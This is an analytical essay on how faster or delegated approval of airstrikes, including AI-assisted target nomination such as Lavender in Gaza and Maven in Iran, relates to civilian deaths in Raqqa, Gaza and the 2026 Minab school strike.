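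Kurdish-led forces took Raqqa with American air support between June and October 2017. The Pentagon acknowledges 178 civilian deaths there. Outside groups have identified 744 people whose deaths they attribute to American strikes. According to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022), Amnesty International and Airwars put the total as high as 1,600.

The Pentagon asked RAND to find out what had happened. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 80 people, including commanders, pilots, aid workers and journalists, and read thousands of pages of strike logs and casualty assessments. According to RAND's summary, which the activist group Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently reposted, nearly all strikes in the battle were dynamic. Local fighters pinned down by snipers would call for a strike, often leaving American planners only minutes to assess the building and look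 for civilians. The local forces were running short of men and often preferred to bring down a whole building rather than search it for one sniper.

According to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022), RAND found that the Defense Department had followed its own policies, which go beyond the law of war. RAND did not accuse anyone of a crime. Officials were supposed to investigate whenever American forces had more likely than not killed a civilian, but in practice they wanted much stronger proof.

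### Whether looser approval caused more harm

The timing makes it hard to test whether civilians died because colonels and sergeants approved strikes that generals would have stopped. Iraqi forces began their assault on Mosul in October 2016, Tactical Directive 1 loosened the rules late that year, and the battle for Raqqa followed in 2017. Both cities were large and full of trapped civilians, so a rise in deaths after 2016 could reflect either the looser rules or the move to urban fighting.

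In December 2017, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a review of civilian casualties from 2015 to 2017, according to the Department of Defense. The review concluded that delegating authority over strikes "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties".

That sentence should be read with caution. The military's casualty records left out many deaths and seem to have understated mistaken identity, the error that a stricter approver might have caught. The Nuhanovic Foundation notes that two members of the review team dissented on this point and insisted that misidentification was a main cause of civilian deaths. One of them, Lewis, told Khan that almost all of his findings had been cut from the report. The word "directly" also leaves out the possibility that easier approval could raise the toll by allowing more strikes, without making any single strike more likely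 to go wrong.

But some of the worst errors came before approval authority moved down to colonels, and several came from the slow, planned process. In June 2015, when approval rules were at their strictest, Dutch aircraft bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. American specialists had reworked the plan until their model predicted no civilian deaths, because the Dutch would not fly the mission otherwise. The explosives inside blew up and killed as many as 70 people, many of them from displaced families squatting nearby. The planners had worked to bring the estimate down to the strict limit, but the model did not predict how large the second explosion would be.

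In July 2016 a special operations unit bombed what it believed were ISIS staging areas at Tokhar, in Syria. The New York Times counted more than 120 dead villagers, but military investigators estimated that 7 to 24 civilians might have died among the fighters.

At the sites that Khan's team visited, misidentification was just as common in strikes planned far in advance as in hurried ones. But if the percentages refer to the 35 sites with witnesses, this finding rests on about six incidents, which is too few to rule out a large difference between the two kinds of strike.

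Other conditions changed along with the rules. Airwars' *Death in the City* (2018) names the intensity of an assault and the density of the population as the main drivers of harm in cities. ISIS herded civilians into front-line positions. Drones were in short supply during both battles, and analysts sometimes judged an area clear of civilians after an 11-second scan. CNN's Ellie Kaufman reported that RAND thought strategic choices had mattered more in Raqqa, including the decisions to surround the city and to rely on air power to keep American troops out of danger. Surrounding the city made it much harder for civilians to leave.

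Delegation in itself was probably a minor cause of the civilian harm. In most cases of harm at the visited sites, nobody had noticed that civilians were there, and a general looking at the same 11 seconds of video would have missed them too. The civilians would have had a better chance if someone had watched the building for longer or known that families gathered in one house when the fighting came close. Looser approval probably caused harm by letting strikes go ahead before anyone had looked that long, which was common in Raqqa because fighters were calling for help. The self-defence strikes may be an exception. If the allegations about Talon Anvil are right, the cell used the self-defence rule to avoid scrutiny of targets that posed no urgent threat, and a proper review might have stopped some of those strikes.

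### The commanders' case against delay

Many officers thought that the slow process did more harm than the fast one. In 2015 the New York Times reported that Iraqi commanders and some American officers complained that fear of killing civilians was leaving obvious ISIS targets untouched. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, made the same complaint in The Washington Times (2016), arguing that attempting "immaculate warfare" was self-defeating because air power could have broken up ISIS quickly within the law. The Intercept (2015) ridiculed the idea that the United States cared too much about civilians.

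Every extra month of ISIS rule meant more killings, more forced recruits and more time for ISIS to dig tunnels and lay mines in cities that still had to be retaken. Slow air support also led to deaths among the Iraqi and Syrian soldiers fighting on the ground. Major General Joseph Martin, who commanded the coalition's land forces, said that Tactical Directive 1 brought a "tremendous" gain in responsiveness and let Iraqi troops advance faster. RAND's work on Raqqa gives this argument some support, because RAND faulted the coalition for not doing enough to weaken ISIS positions with precision strikes before the battle began.

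Lambeth judges that early caution needlessly prolonged the war by two years or more. He attributes this to slow approval, but also to a late start, a vague aim and too much effort spent on targets of little importance. Iraq's army also had to recover from its collapse in 2014 before it could retake Mosul, however fast the Americans approved strikes. Nobody seems to have estimated how many people died because a strike on a particular target was delayed.

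Delay can also make the review less accurate. Before the assault on Tabqa in March 2017, American officers had identified two buildings as ISIS headquarters, each based on a single report. For tactical reasons, commanders delayed the strikes until local forces were pushing into the town. By then the reports were months old, and the final check for civilians was one minute of video for one building and less than two for the other. The strikes on these and two other targets in the town killed at least ten civilians.

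## Gaza: relaxed evidence rules and approvals in seconds

Israel began the Gaza war in October 2023 with a stock of targets that its analysts had built up slowly. People who spoke to the Washington Post, for an investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, said analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources and keep the information current. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target before it could enter the military's "target bank".

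Intelligence officers told Abraham, who wrote for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that in earlier wars the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, because such a strike often killed the whole family. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and phone number, and know when he was at home. Officers could manage this because the list held only a few dozen names. An interviewee told the Associated Press that a team of up to 20 people used to need a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike, according to a passage quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering.

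### Every fighter becomes a target

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked southern Israel, Israel's high command let mid-ranking officers strike Hamas's lowest-ranking fighters as well as its commanders, and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Kingsley (2024) revealed this order in the New York Times article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*. The newspaper's reporters had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets.

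Most of the people the order added were probably lawful targets. The Israeli military (IDF) told the Guardian that any member of an organised armed group may be attacked, and an officer who criticised the civilian toll told Abraham the same. Kingsley reports that the definition of a target also included lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. Their status as lawful targets is more open to dispute.

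But the number of people who needed vetting rose from a few dozen to tens of thousands. Israel had not routinely tracked junior fighters before the war, according to a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., so the military turned to Lavender for names. At its peak, the software marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. The air force had also used up much of the old target bank within days.

The military also briefly had something close to a throughput limit. Late on 8 October, the high command ordered that strikes in Gaza could together endanger no more than 500 civilians a day. Military officials told Kingsley this was a precaution to cap the number of daily strikes, though Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, said officers might have read it as a quota to fill. The high command removed the limit two days later, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were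 legal.

### From two pieces of intelligence to the sound of a voice

The Washington Post's sources said the rule had been that officers needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to back up a prediction from Lavender. At the start of the war the military cut this to one. One intelligence officer told the newspaper that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration at all. Another person said that at times soldiers only had to confirm that the target was male. That person accepted halving the work in wartime, but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work".

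Abraham's sources similarly said that about two weeks into the war, after officers had checked a sample of Lavender's output, the military let officers adopt the system's lists without looking at the raw intelligence. For suspected junior militants, they said, the only remaining check was an officer listening to the target's voice. Hamas's military wing has no women, so a woman's voice meant that the software had probably made a mistake.

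That check could not catch the most common error. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, an older brother or some other man. Any of these men would pass the check, so the mistake would be caught only if someone noticed it at a later stage.

Soldiers also used facial recognition to compare live photographs of people inside their homes with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database, which was a better way to tell two brothers apart. A soldier told the Washington Post that the matches appeared accurate, but that some colleagues worried about relying on them. A match shows that the man in the house is the man in the database, but he may have left Hamas years ago or been listed by mistake.

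When targets ran short, B.'s unit lowered the score threshold, which made the missing checks more dangerous because false positives were probably more common among the people this added. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers told Abraham that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. Software trained on such people will tend to give high scores to civilians who use their phones in similar ways, and listening to their voices would not reveal that they were civilians.

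At least eight officers told Kingsley that the amount of verification varied by unit. Some officers counted a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his own role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, it was enough that Lavender listed him.

### What took 20 seconds

The best-known figure from Abraham's investigation is B.'s estimate of how he himself worked. He said that he would "invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage" and that he did dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval. Six officers spoke to Abraham, and more than one described the male-only check, but the 20-second figure comes from B. alone.

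By B.'s account, he spent only 20 seconds on whether a target was a fighter, and he used that time to check the target's sex. He said that he had done fuller checks at first but dropped them once the system seemed to be right most of the time. Before a strike, a target who passed still needed a collateral damage check and the military had to find him at home, so the time from nomination to strike was longer than 20 seconds.

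Later accounts have overstated the testimony. An article in the London Review of Books says whistleblowers described commanders being given as little as 20 seconds to approve bombings. But B. was describing an intelligence officer's check, and he did not say that anyone had set him a time limit. The Guardian's report is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper, as Fortune (2024) noted.

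The Washington Post's range of three minutes to five hours came from separate interviews about the early days of the war, when about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the military's target centre. The shortest of these checks took nine times as long as B.'s.

Both accounts can be true. The Post's range covers both buildings and people, and possibly senior commanders as well as foot soldiers. B. was describing suspected junior militants after the military relaxed its rules. The Post's sources also said soldiers sometimes confirmed only the target's sex, which would rarely take three minutes.

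### Whether the reviewers ran out of time

B.'s own figures don't fit the obvious explanation for such short checks, that there were too many targets and too few people. If "dozens" meant 60 targets a day, he spent 20 minutes a day on them. In a twelve-hour shift, he could have spent 12 minutes on each. He presumably had other work, but even two hours a day would have given him two minutes per target, enough to ask who else might be using the phone.

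A rough calculation for the whole campaign supports the same conclusion. The military said it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November 2023, according to *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay by Ben Daniel (2026) for +972. That is about 430 a day. If the 300 soldiers in the target centre each worked twelve hours a day, they had more than eight hours of staff time for every target struck. If only 100 of them vetted targets, and they looked at three nominations for each one that led to a strike, they would still have had about 55 minutes of staff time per nomination.

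The pace was faster at the start. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) collects Israeli air force announcements that imply 36 targets an hour over the first 100 hours, which would cut the 55 minutes to about 28. Many of those early targets came from the bank, so analysts had already vetted them at least once. Other units also proposed targets, but they had their own analysts.

The old procedure was too slow for the number of strikes. If approving one strike took 20 people a full day, 300 people could approve 15 a day, but the military was carrying out nearly 30 times as many. A shortage of staff explains why the military gave up the old standard for most targets, but not why the check on a junior suspect fell to seconds when reviewers seem to have had minutes or even an hour.

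Seven officials and soldiers told Kingsley that early in the war they often lacked the time or resources to watch low-ranking militants closely. Tracing the phones of a building's other residents could take more than an hour, and officers could not keep up with the intercepted calls by hand. The military had partly caused this shortage. Before the war, Unit 8200 had cut Arabic-language specialists while it hired engineers, the Post reported, and an internal audit had found that some of its Arabic-processing software could not process key slang.

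Lawyers may have been scarcer than analysts. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, estimates that perhaps ten were on duty for targeting at any one time in the first week, and finds it implausible that they could review 36 targets an hour diligently. At that rate, each target would get almost 17 minutes of one lawyer's time, which might be enough for a rocket launcher in a field but probably not for a crowded block of flats. In a reply below the article, Brian Cox, a former US military lawyer, argued that not every target needs a lawyer's review, because trained commanders can apply the law themselves. Elliott answered that Israel relies on legal review when it claims its strikes are lawful, so it is fair to ask how much review there was.

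The check was not necessarily urgent, either. Eight officers told Kingsley that hours often passed between the estimate of civilian risk and the strike. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women. A target's location can change in minutes, but his membership in Hamas rarely changes within hours. An officer could have spent longer checking that membership while the military waited for the target to come home or for an aircraft to become free.

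### Junior targets, demands for volume and trust in the software

The officers gave other reasons for the short checks. One told Abraham that verification was worth an intelligence officer's time only when the target was a senior commander. For a junior militant, he said, the military accepted the software's margin of error, including the risk of attacking the wrong person.

Giving the scarcest reviewers the most important targets makes sense, but the case for it is weakened because a mistake does no less harm when the target's supposed rank is low. If the man is not a fighter, the strike kills a civilian and perhaps his family too. Low rank is, if anything, a reason to wait, since the military loses little by delaying a strike on one junior fighter. Delaying strikes on thousands of them at once would have mattered more to the military, with Israeli infantry about to enter Gaza.

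Commanders also wanted more targets. Five officers told Kingsley that the military encouraged many of their colleagues to propose a certain number of targets each day. One of Abraham's sources said he had added about 1,200 people to the software that tracked when targets came home, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped. In the London Review of Books, a reservist called David said the military turned his surveillance unit into a targeting unit when the war began. Many of the people it had been watching had no part in Hamas's military operations. David said his superiors wanted to show success and "lowered their standards".

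This is probably the best explanation for the unused minutes. An officer who spends 12 minutes on a file will sometimes find a reason to reject it, which leaves the unit with one fewer target to report. If superiors count targets but not mistakes, the officer has little reason to look. Kingsley found that the military rarely tried to count the civilians killed, even when it reviewed a strike afterwards.

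Finally, many officers trusted the software. B. said that it had "proven itself", and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He had a point about the soldiers' state of mind, but it supports letting software choose the nominations, not dropping the human check on them. A grieving soldier who reviews Lavender's list can only remove names from it, so at worst he removes none and the list is as accurate as it was before.

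In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that reviews were hurried because of a mix of automation bias, pressure for quantity and fatigue. Fatigue is plausible, since David worked from early morning until late at night, seven days a week. Automation bias fits less well, because Abraham's sources knew of the 10 percent error rate and said that the military expected mistakes, which it "treated statistically". If the sources are right, commanders had decided that the errors were acceptable, and more attentive officers following the same rules would have approved much the same list.

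### The military's denial

The Israeli military rejects this account in a statement that it last updated on 19 October 2026 (IDF, 2024). It repeats that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and adds that an entry there cannot by itself justify treating someone as a target. The IDF says a trained analyst must examine the intelligence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after individually assessing the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. The IDF says Gospel's suggestions also need thorough examination.

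The military told the Guardian that it does not use any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It denied to the New York Times that its policy ever allowed analysts to rely on a Lavender listing alone, and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did.

These statements describe rules but include no figures on their use in practice, such as how long an examination took or how many suggestions analysts rejected. *Lavender and Gospel* quotes an earlier military statement about Gospel that describes the goal as a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A high rate of agreement could result from good software and careful analysts, or from analysts who approved everything.

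### Whether both accounts can be true

Elliott argues that the military's and the officers' accounts are largely compatible. He reads the military as describing what the tools were designed to do and how the process is supposed to run, and the officers as describing how people used the tools in the first weeks of the war. He points out that the military has not explicitly denied the reported 20-second approvals. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, gives some support to the official version, saying that lawyers and commanders sometimes rejected targets proposed by the software and sent them back.

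Cox objected that Elliott was basing an accusation of war crimes on unnamed sources whose reliability outsiders could not judge. The objection is fair for any single witness's account, and especially for the 20-second figure. It is weaker against the general claim that some units dropped most of their checks, because three news organisations reported this from their own interviews, though some officers may have spoken to more than one of them.

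The New York Times investigation supports each side on a different point. Sixteen soldiers and officials told the newspaper that Lavender was one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which is close to the military's description. But three officers said that some units treated a listing in it as confirmation. Even a plain database can lead to rubber-stamping if officers treat everyone in it as a target.

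The military says that it has no system for predicting whether someone is a terrorist, but three people told the Washington Post that Lavender gave each person a score for exactly that. The denial also conflicts with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described software that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. He did not name Lavender and may have been describing another program, but the lecture shows that the unit used software of this kind.

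The superiors who would supposedly have overruled a careless analyst first had to know that the analyst had relied on Lavender alone. Former senior officials told the Post that intelligence reports to commanders typically did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. One doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew. Unless this changed during the war, a superior officer would have had trouble spotting the cases that broke the rule.

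Outsiders have not been able to determine how common these cases were. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In a press release, *Gaza*, it said it could not document when and where the military used them, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence.

More testimony appeared in September 2026 in the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Israeli military's acronym for collateral damage. It draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). In *‘NAZA’*, film-makers Abraham and Szor (2026) argue that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. Abraham also reported the Lavender story, and some of the 24 may be the officers who spoke to him in 2024, so the film is not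 fully independent evidence. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* presented the other side in an interview about how the military uses AI to estimate and reduce collateral damage. Better estimates could protect a target's neighbours but would not help a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked as a fighter.

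## Iran in 2026: a thousand targets in a day and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), written by a serving US Air Force officer. The first day's rate was about 42 targets an hour, slightly above the 36 an hour that Israeli announcements imply for the opening of the Gaza war. US Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Israel had struck another 3,400 by then. The American pace slowed after the first day. It averaged about 460 targets a day from 28 February to 11 March and about 290 a day for the rest of the 38 days.

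The Post reported that during the planning, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who described much the same role. Accounts of what Claude did inside Maven differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets and only helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Part of the difference may be wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it.

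Many of the targets were identified long before the software existed. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had spent decades preparing target lists for a war with Iran. Staff could have reviewed most of the targets weeks or years earlier, so the first day's pace is a poor guide to how long anyone spent on each one. The long preparation also means that some of those reviews were very old.

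### Which work went from days to seconds

Admiral Cooper said that AI cut hours or days of work to seconds, but he was vague about which work he meant and spoke mainly of sifting data. The most specific example comes from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said that AI cut the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This helps the crew, but passing along a warning doesn't require anyone to decide whether a building is a lawful target.

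Some evidence suggests that review also became faster. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that relied on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. (The headline goes further than the article, which describes AI as one cause among several.) By this account, staff used to take hours to build and vet lists of proposed targets, and with Maven they took minutes. The number of targets on each list is not public, so the time spent per target can't be calculated.

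The Pentagon also has not said how many people vetted the targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which keeps the main target database, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery, have dozens or hundreds of analysts at the regional commands, according to the New York Times. In the weeks before the war, planners added hundreds of locations to the target set. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the volume could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts working at Central Command. By 11 March the military was sending in more analysts, which suggests it had started the war with too few.

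According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people to fill the posts.

### How a school stayed on the target list

Shajareh Tayyebeh was a two-storey elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, on land that had once been part of the base.

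Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and nearby watchtowers were gone. The New York Times also found three new public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013, according to visual investigations cited by ProPublica. Images from December 2025 show people playing in the yard, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a Chinese news agency's summary of a CNN report.

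An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, so the correction never reached the commanders who later used the entry. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database, according to the Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times report.

According to the same summary, the New York Times found that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, its age can't fully explain the mistake, because Bloomberg found that an image from 2018 already showed a football pitch and playground markings. Either a reviewer looked at a picture of a school and accepted its label as a naval facility, or nobody looked at the picture.

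The DIA had two target databases. The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual data entry. Its replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is years late. CNN's sources said that both databases carried notices saying staff had to update the Iranian entries before using them.

In the final stage before the war, senior Pentagon leaders pressed Central Command and its analysts to supply targets quickly. With little time, the analysts updated "high-level" targets first, according to 袁, citing CNN. These were missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most directly threatened American forces. Fixed sites had lower priority, and the Turkish outlet Harici reports that this is why the information on the Minab site stayed out of date.

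Commanders then approved targets based on intelligence that nobody had updated. According to Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, three sources told CNN that senior officers had been warned that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of them said the officers went ahead out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists.

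When the file reached Central Command, the DIA's code for the school building still marked it as a military target, and officers there used that information to create the strike coordinates. The Post's sources disagreed about what the Americans thought they were hitting. One said the building was an approved target, identified as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area and could not say whether the missiles had hit the wrong place or the intelligence was wrong. Later reporting suggests the intelligence was wrong.

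At least two further checks might have stopped the strike. One was optional vetting by outside agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command requested it. Another was a review by the command's own civilian harm team, which had shrunk from ten people to one in 2025. According to Erfan's summary, no civilian harm official reviewed the site before the strike.

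Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It raised no flag on the Minab file.

The first missile hit at about 11:20 a.m., according to accounts collected by Airwars (2026). The war had begun that morning, and the school had just announced it was closing. Teachers were phoning parents to ask them to fetch their children. The principal and a teacher moved one group of pupils to the prayer room, and a second missile struck there.

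### Counting the dead

Airwars has identified by name at least 157 people killed, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. It counts at least 95 wounded. An earlier Airwars count listed 152 dead, including 117 children.

In April the Minab prosecutor revised Iran's death toll from 168 to a final 156, which includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

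Higher figures from the first weeks still circulate. Iranian officials said in March that at least 175 people had died, and state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 teachers, as quoted in CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The state media figures add up to 182, but that sum may count the teachers twice, because the prosecutor treated 168 as the earlier total for everyone.

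### An investigation nobody outside has read

The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October 2026. Outsiders know about the cause mainly from anonymous officials, satellite images and videos, and several news reports rely on the same few sources.

The US military seems to have known early that it was responsible. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran on 7 March, saying its munitions had "no accuracy whatsoever". A video verified by the New York Times shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door, and the United States is the only country in the fighting known to have Tomahawks.

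Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives the fullest account of the inquiry. Within a week, analysts finished the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which determine whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike and suspected that leaders feared an embarrassing result. A year earlier, a DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director lost his job.

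A US official gave Cohen another explanation. The official said a general from outside Central Command was running a separate investigation, meant to replace the third stage because an independent body should examine a mistake this serious. The general submitted findings in April. Central Command then needed more time, the official said, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

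That could explain why the report was slow, but not why Central Command reportedly let only a handful of officers see what the investigator had learned from interviews. That information could have helped officers who were still choosing targets in Iran, possibly from the same old entries.

Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for the report, Stewart and Ali (2026) wrote in July in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. That month Senator Kaine (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and why this target stayed on the list for years after the 2019 warning. He set a deadline of 14 August. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon says publicly that the investigation continues. Trump told Fox News that old intelligence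 or an American mistake was possible, but that he doubted there could be a conclusive report.

The findings also bear on whether the attackers met the customary duty to verify, which Human Rights Watch (2026) cites. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A commander could answer that re-vetting every site was not feasible, but that defence is weaker if commanders could see in the databases which entries needed checking and could have left those sites for later.

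### Bad data, hurried people or trusted software

By all accounts, the preliminary American inquiry attributed the school strike to old data. Such errors predate AI targeting. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

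In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported for Semafor that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the analysts, who they said had missed changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have found the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Officials also told the New York Times that the error was probably human and unlikely to have come from new technology.

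This is good evidence that no algorithm mistook a playground for a naval base, but it is weaker evidence of how people reviewed the target. The Semafor article appeared in March, four months before CNN reported the ignored warnings, and much of it describes what reviewers normally do. For example, it says human reviewers "would have" looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but Albergotti's sources did not say that anyone had done so at Minab. The article also says that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target, but if CNN's sources are right, the database itself contained a reason.

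A mistake can be both a human error and a result of relying on software. If an officer expects Maven to flag old intelligence, sees no flag and moves on, he has made a mistake that he might not have made without the software. This kind of automation bias is easy to overlook because the software recommended nothing, and the officer only took the lack of an alert to mean that the intelligence was current.

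The evidence that this happened at Minab is weak. It comes from officials who told Bloomberg what "some" staff expected, and nobody has said how many staff or whether they worked on this target. It also fits poorly with CNN's account, because staff would hardly have needed Maven to find stale entries if the databases had already marked them.

Both accounts could be true if the warnings reached senior commanders but not the people finishing the files. They could also both be true if so many Iranian entries carried the warning that staff stopped noticing it, since a warning on thousands of files gives a reviewer very little information about any one of them. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as embedded in the platform that staff used to develop targets, which makes the second possibility more likely.

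Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has a strong case on the data, because the DIA kept the database and the school was probably on a list before Maven drew on it. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg found that Maven had recommended the site, but a program that ranks an agency's targets will pass on the agency's mistakes. Whether staff had good reason to expect Maven to flag such mistakes depends on how their training and manuals described it, which neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has made public. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence.

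The staff cuts may have removed a check that would have worked. The Pentagon's civilian harm programme, set up in 2022, had about 200 people assigned to it, and former staff told PropPublica that around 90 percent of it was gone. Central Command lost nine posts and later refilled "a handful" of them to help with the Iran campaign. Under the old plan, the staff would have begun mapping where civilians lived, worked and went to school months before the war, and would have updated the no-strike list. Because that work starts from civilian life rather than the target folder, it might well have turned up a school that was already on public maps.

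But the entry was already wrong before the 2025 cuts, when Central Command had its full team. The team presumably had no reason to check every building in Minab until planning for a war began. Critics of the programme also argued that more oversight could make commanders hesitate, and that existing law and targeting rules already protected civilians, but those rules were not enough at Minab.

In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that, because of the cuts, the department "may not comply" with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires (Stars and Stripes, 2026). A spokesperson replied that the department remained committed to minimising civilian harm and meeting its legal obligations. The day the report came out, Cooper dismissed reports of civilian casualties in Iran and said the United States had no way to corroborate reported strikes (The Intercept, 2026).

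Commanders' haste was probably the main reason the school was struck, although bad data had put it on the list. The wrong entry did no harm for years, until officers under pressure to deliver targets used it despite a warning. The staff cuts and any misplaced trust in Maven made it less likely that someone else would step in. This ranking of causes relies heavily on CNN's three anonymous sources, and the unpublished report could overturn it.

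### Whether more minutes would have caught the error

More time with the same folder would probably have changed little, since staff had already reviewed the building several times and kept the label. Repeated reviews help only if they can fail in different ways, and these all seem to have started from the same database entry. If each reviewer checks only whether the folder is complete and correctly filled in, adding reviewers won't make the school less likely to be approved.

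A few minutes spent checking whether the site had changed might have been enough. Comparing a recent satellite image with an old one would have shown the wall and the playground, and so would a public map. An analyst had recorded the change in 2019, but the link between two computer systems failed. Extra reading time at Central Command would not have made up for that failure unless someone had thought to search the other system.

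Rechecking the targets would have taken a manageable amount of time. If an analyst needed half an hour to fetch a new image, compare it with the target folder and search public maps, checking 1,000 first-day targets would take 500 hours. Ten analysts working twelve-hour shifts could finish in under five days. If the full list had 5,000 fixed sites, they would need about three weeks. The half hour is a guess, and a hard case would take far longer, but the United States had been preparing for this war for weeks and had at least dozens of analysts.

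Those analysts were busy with launchers and aircraft. Information about a mobile target can go out of date within hours, so it has to be checked repeatedly, and analysts who always take the urgent files first may never reach the others. Checking the urgent files first made sense as a way to protect American forces. The mistake was to strike the unchecked sites on the first day as if they had been through the same process.

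Commanders could have struck those sites later, because buildings don't move. Waiting would have had some drawbacks, since Trump had made Iran's navy a priority to protect shipping, and Iran might have emptied a real naval facility in the meantime. But the teachers at Minab had already begun sending the children home, and if the strike had come even a few hours later, the missiles would probably have hit an empty school.

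## Whether automated nomination has changed civilian harm

A single mistaken strike, even one as terrible as the one on the school in Minab, can't show whether software has made such mistakes more or less common. To find out, somebody would have to compare strikes that used the software with similar strikes that didn't.

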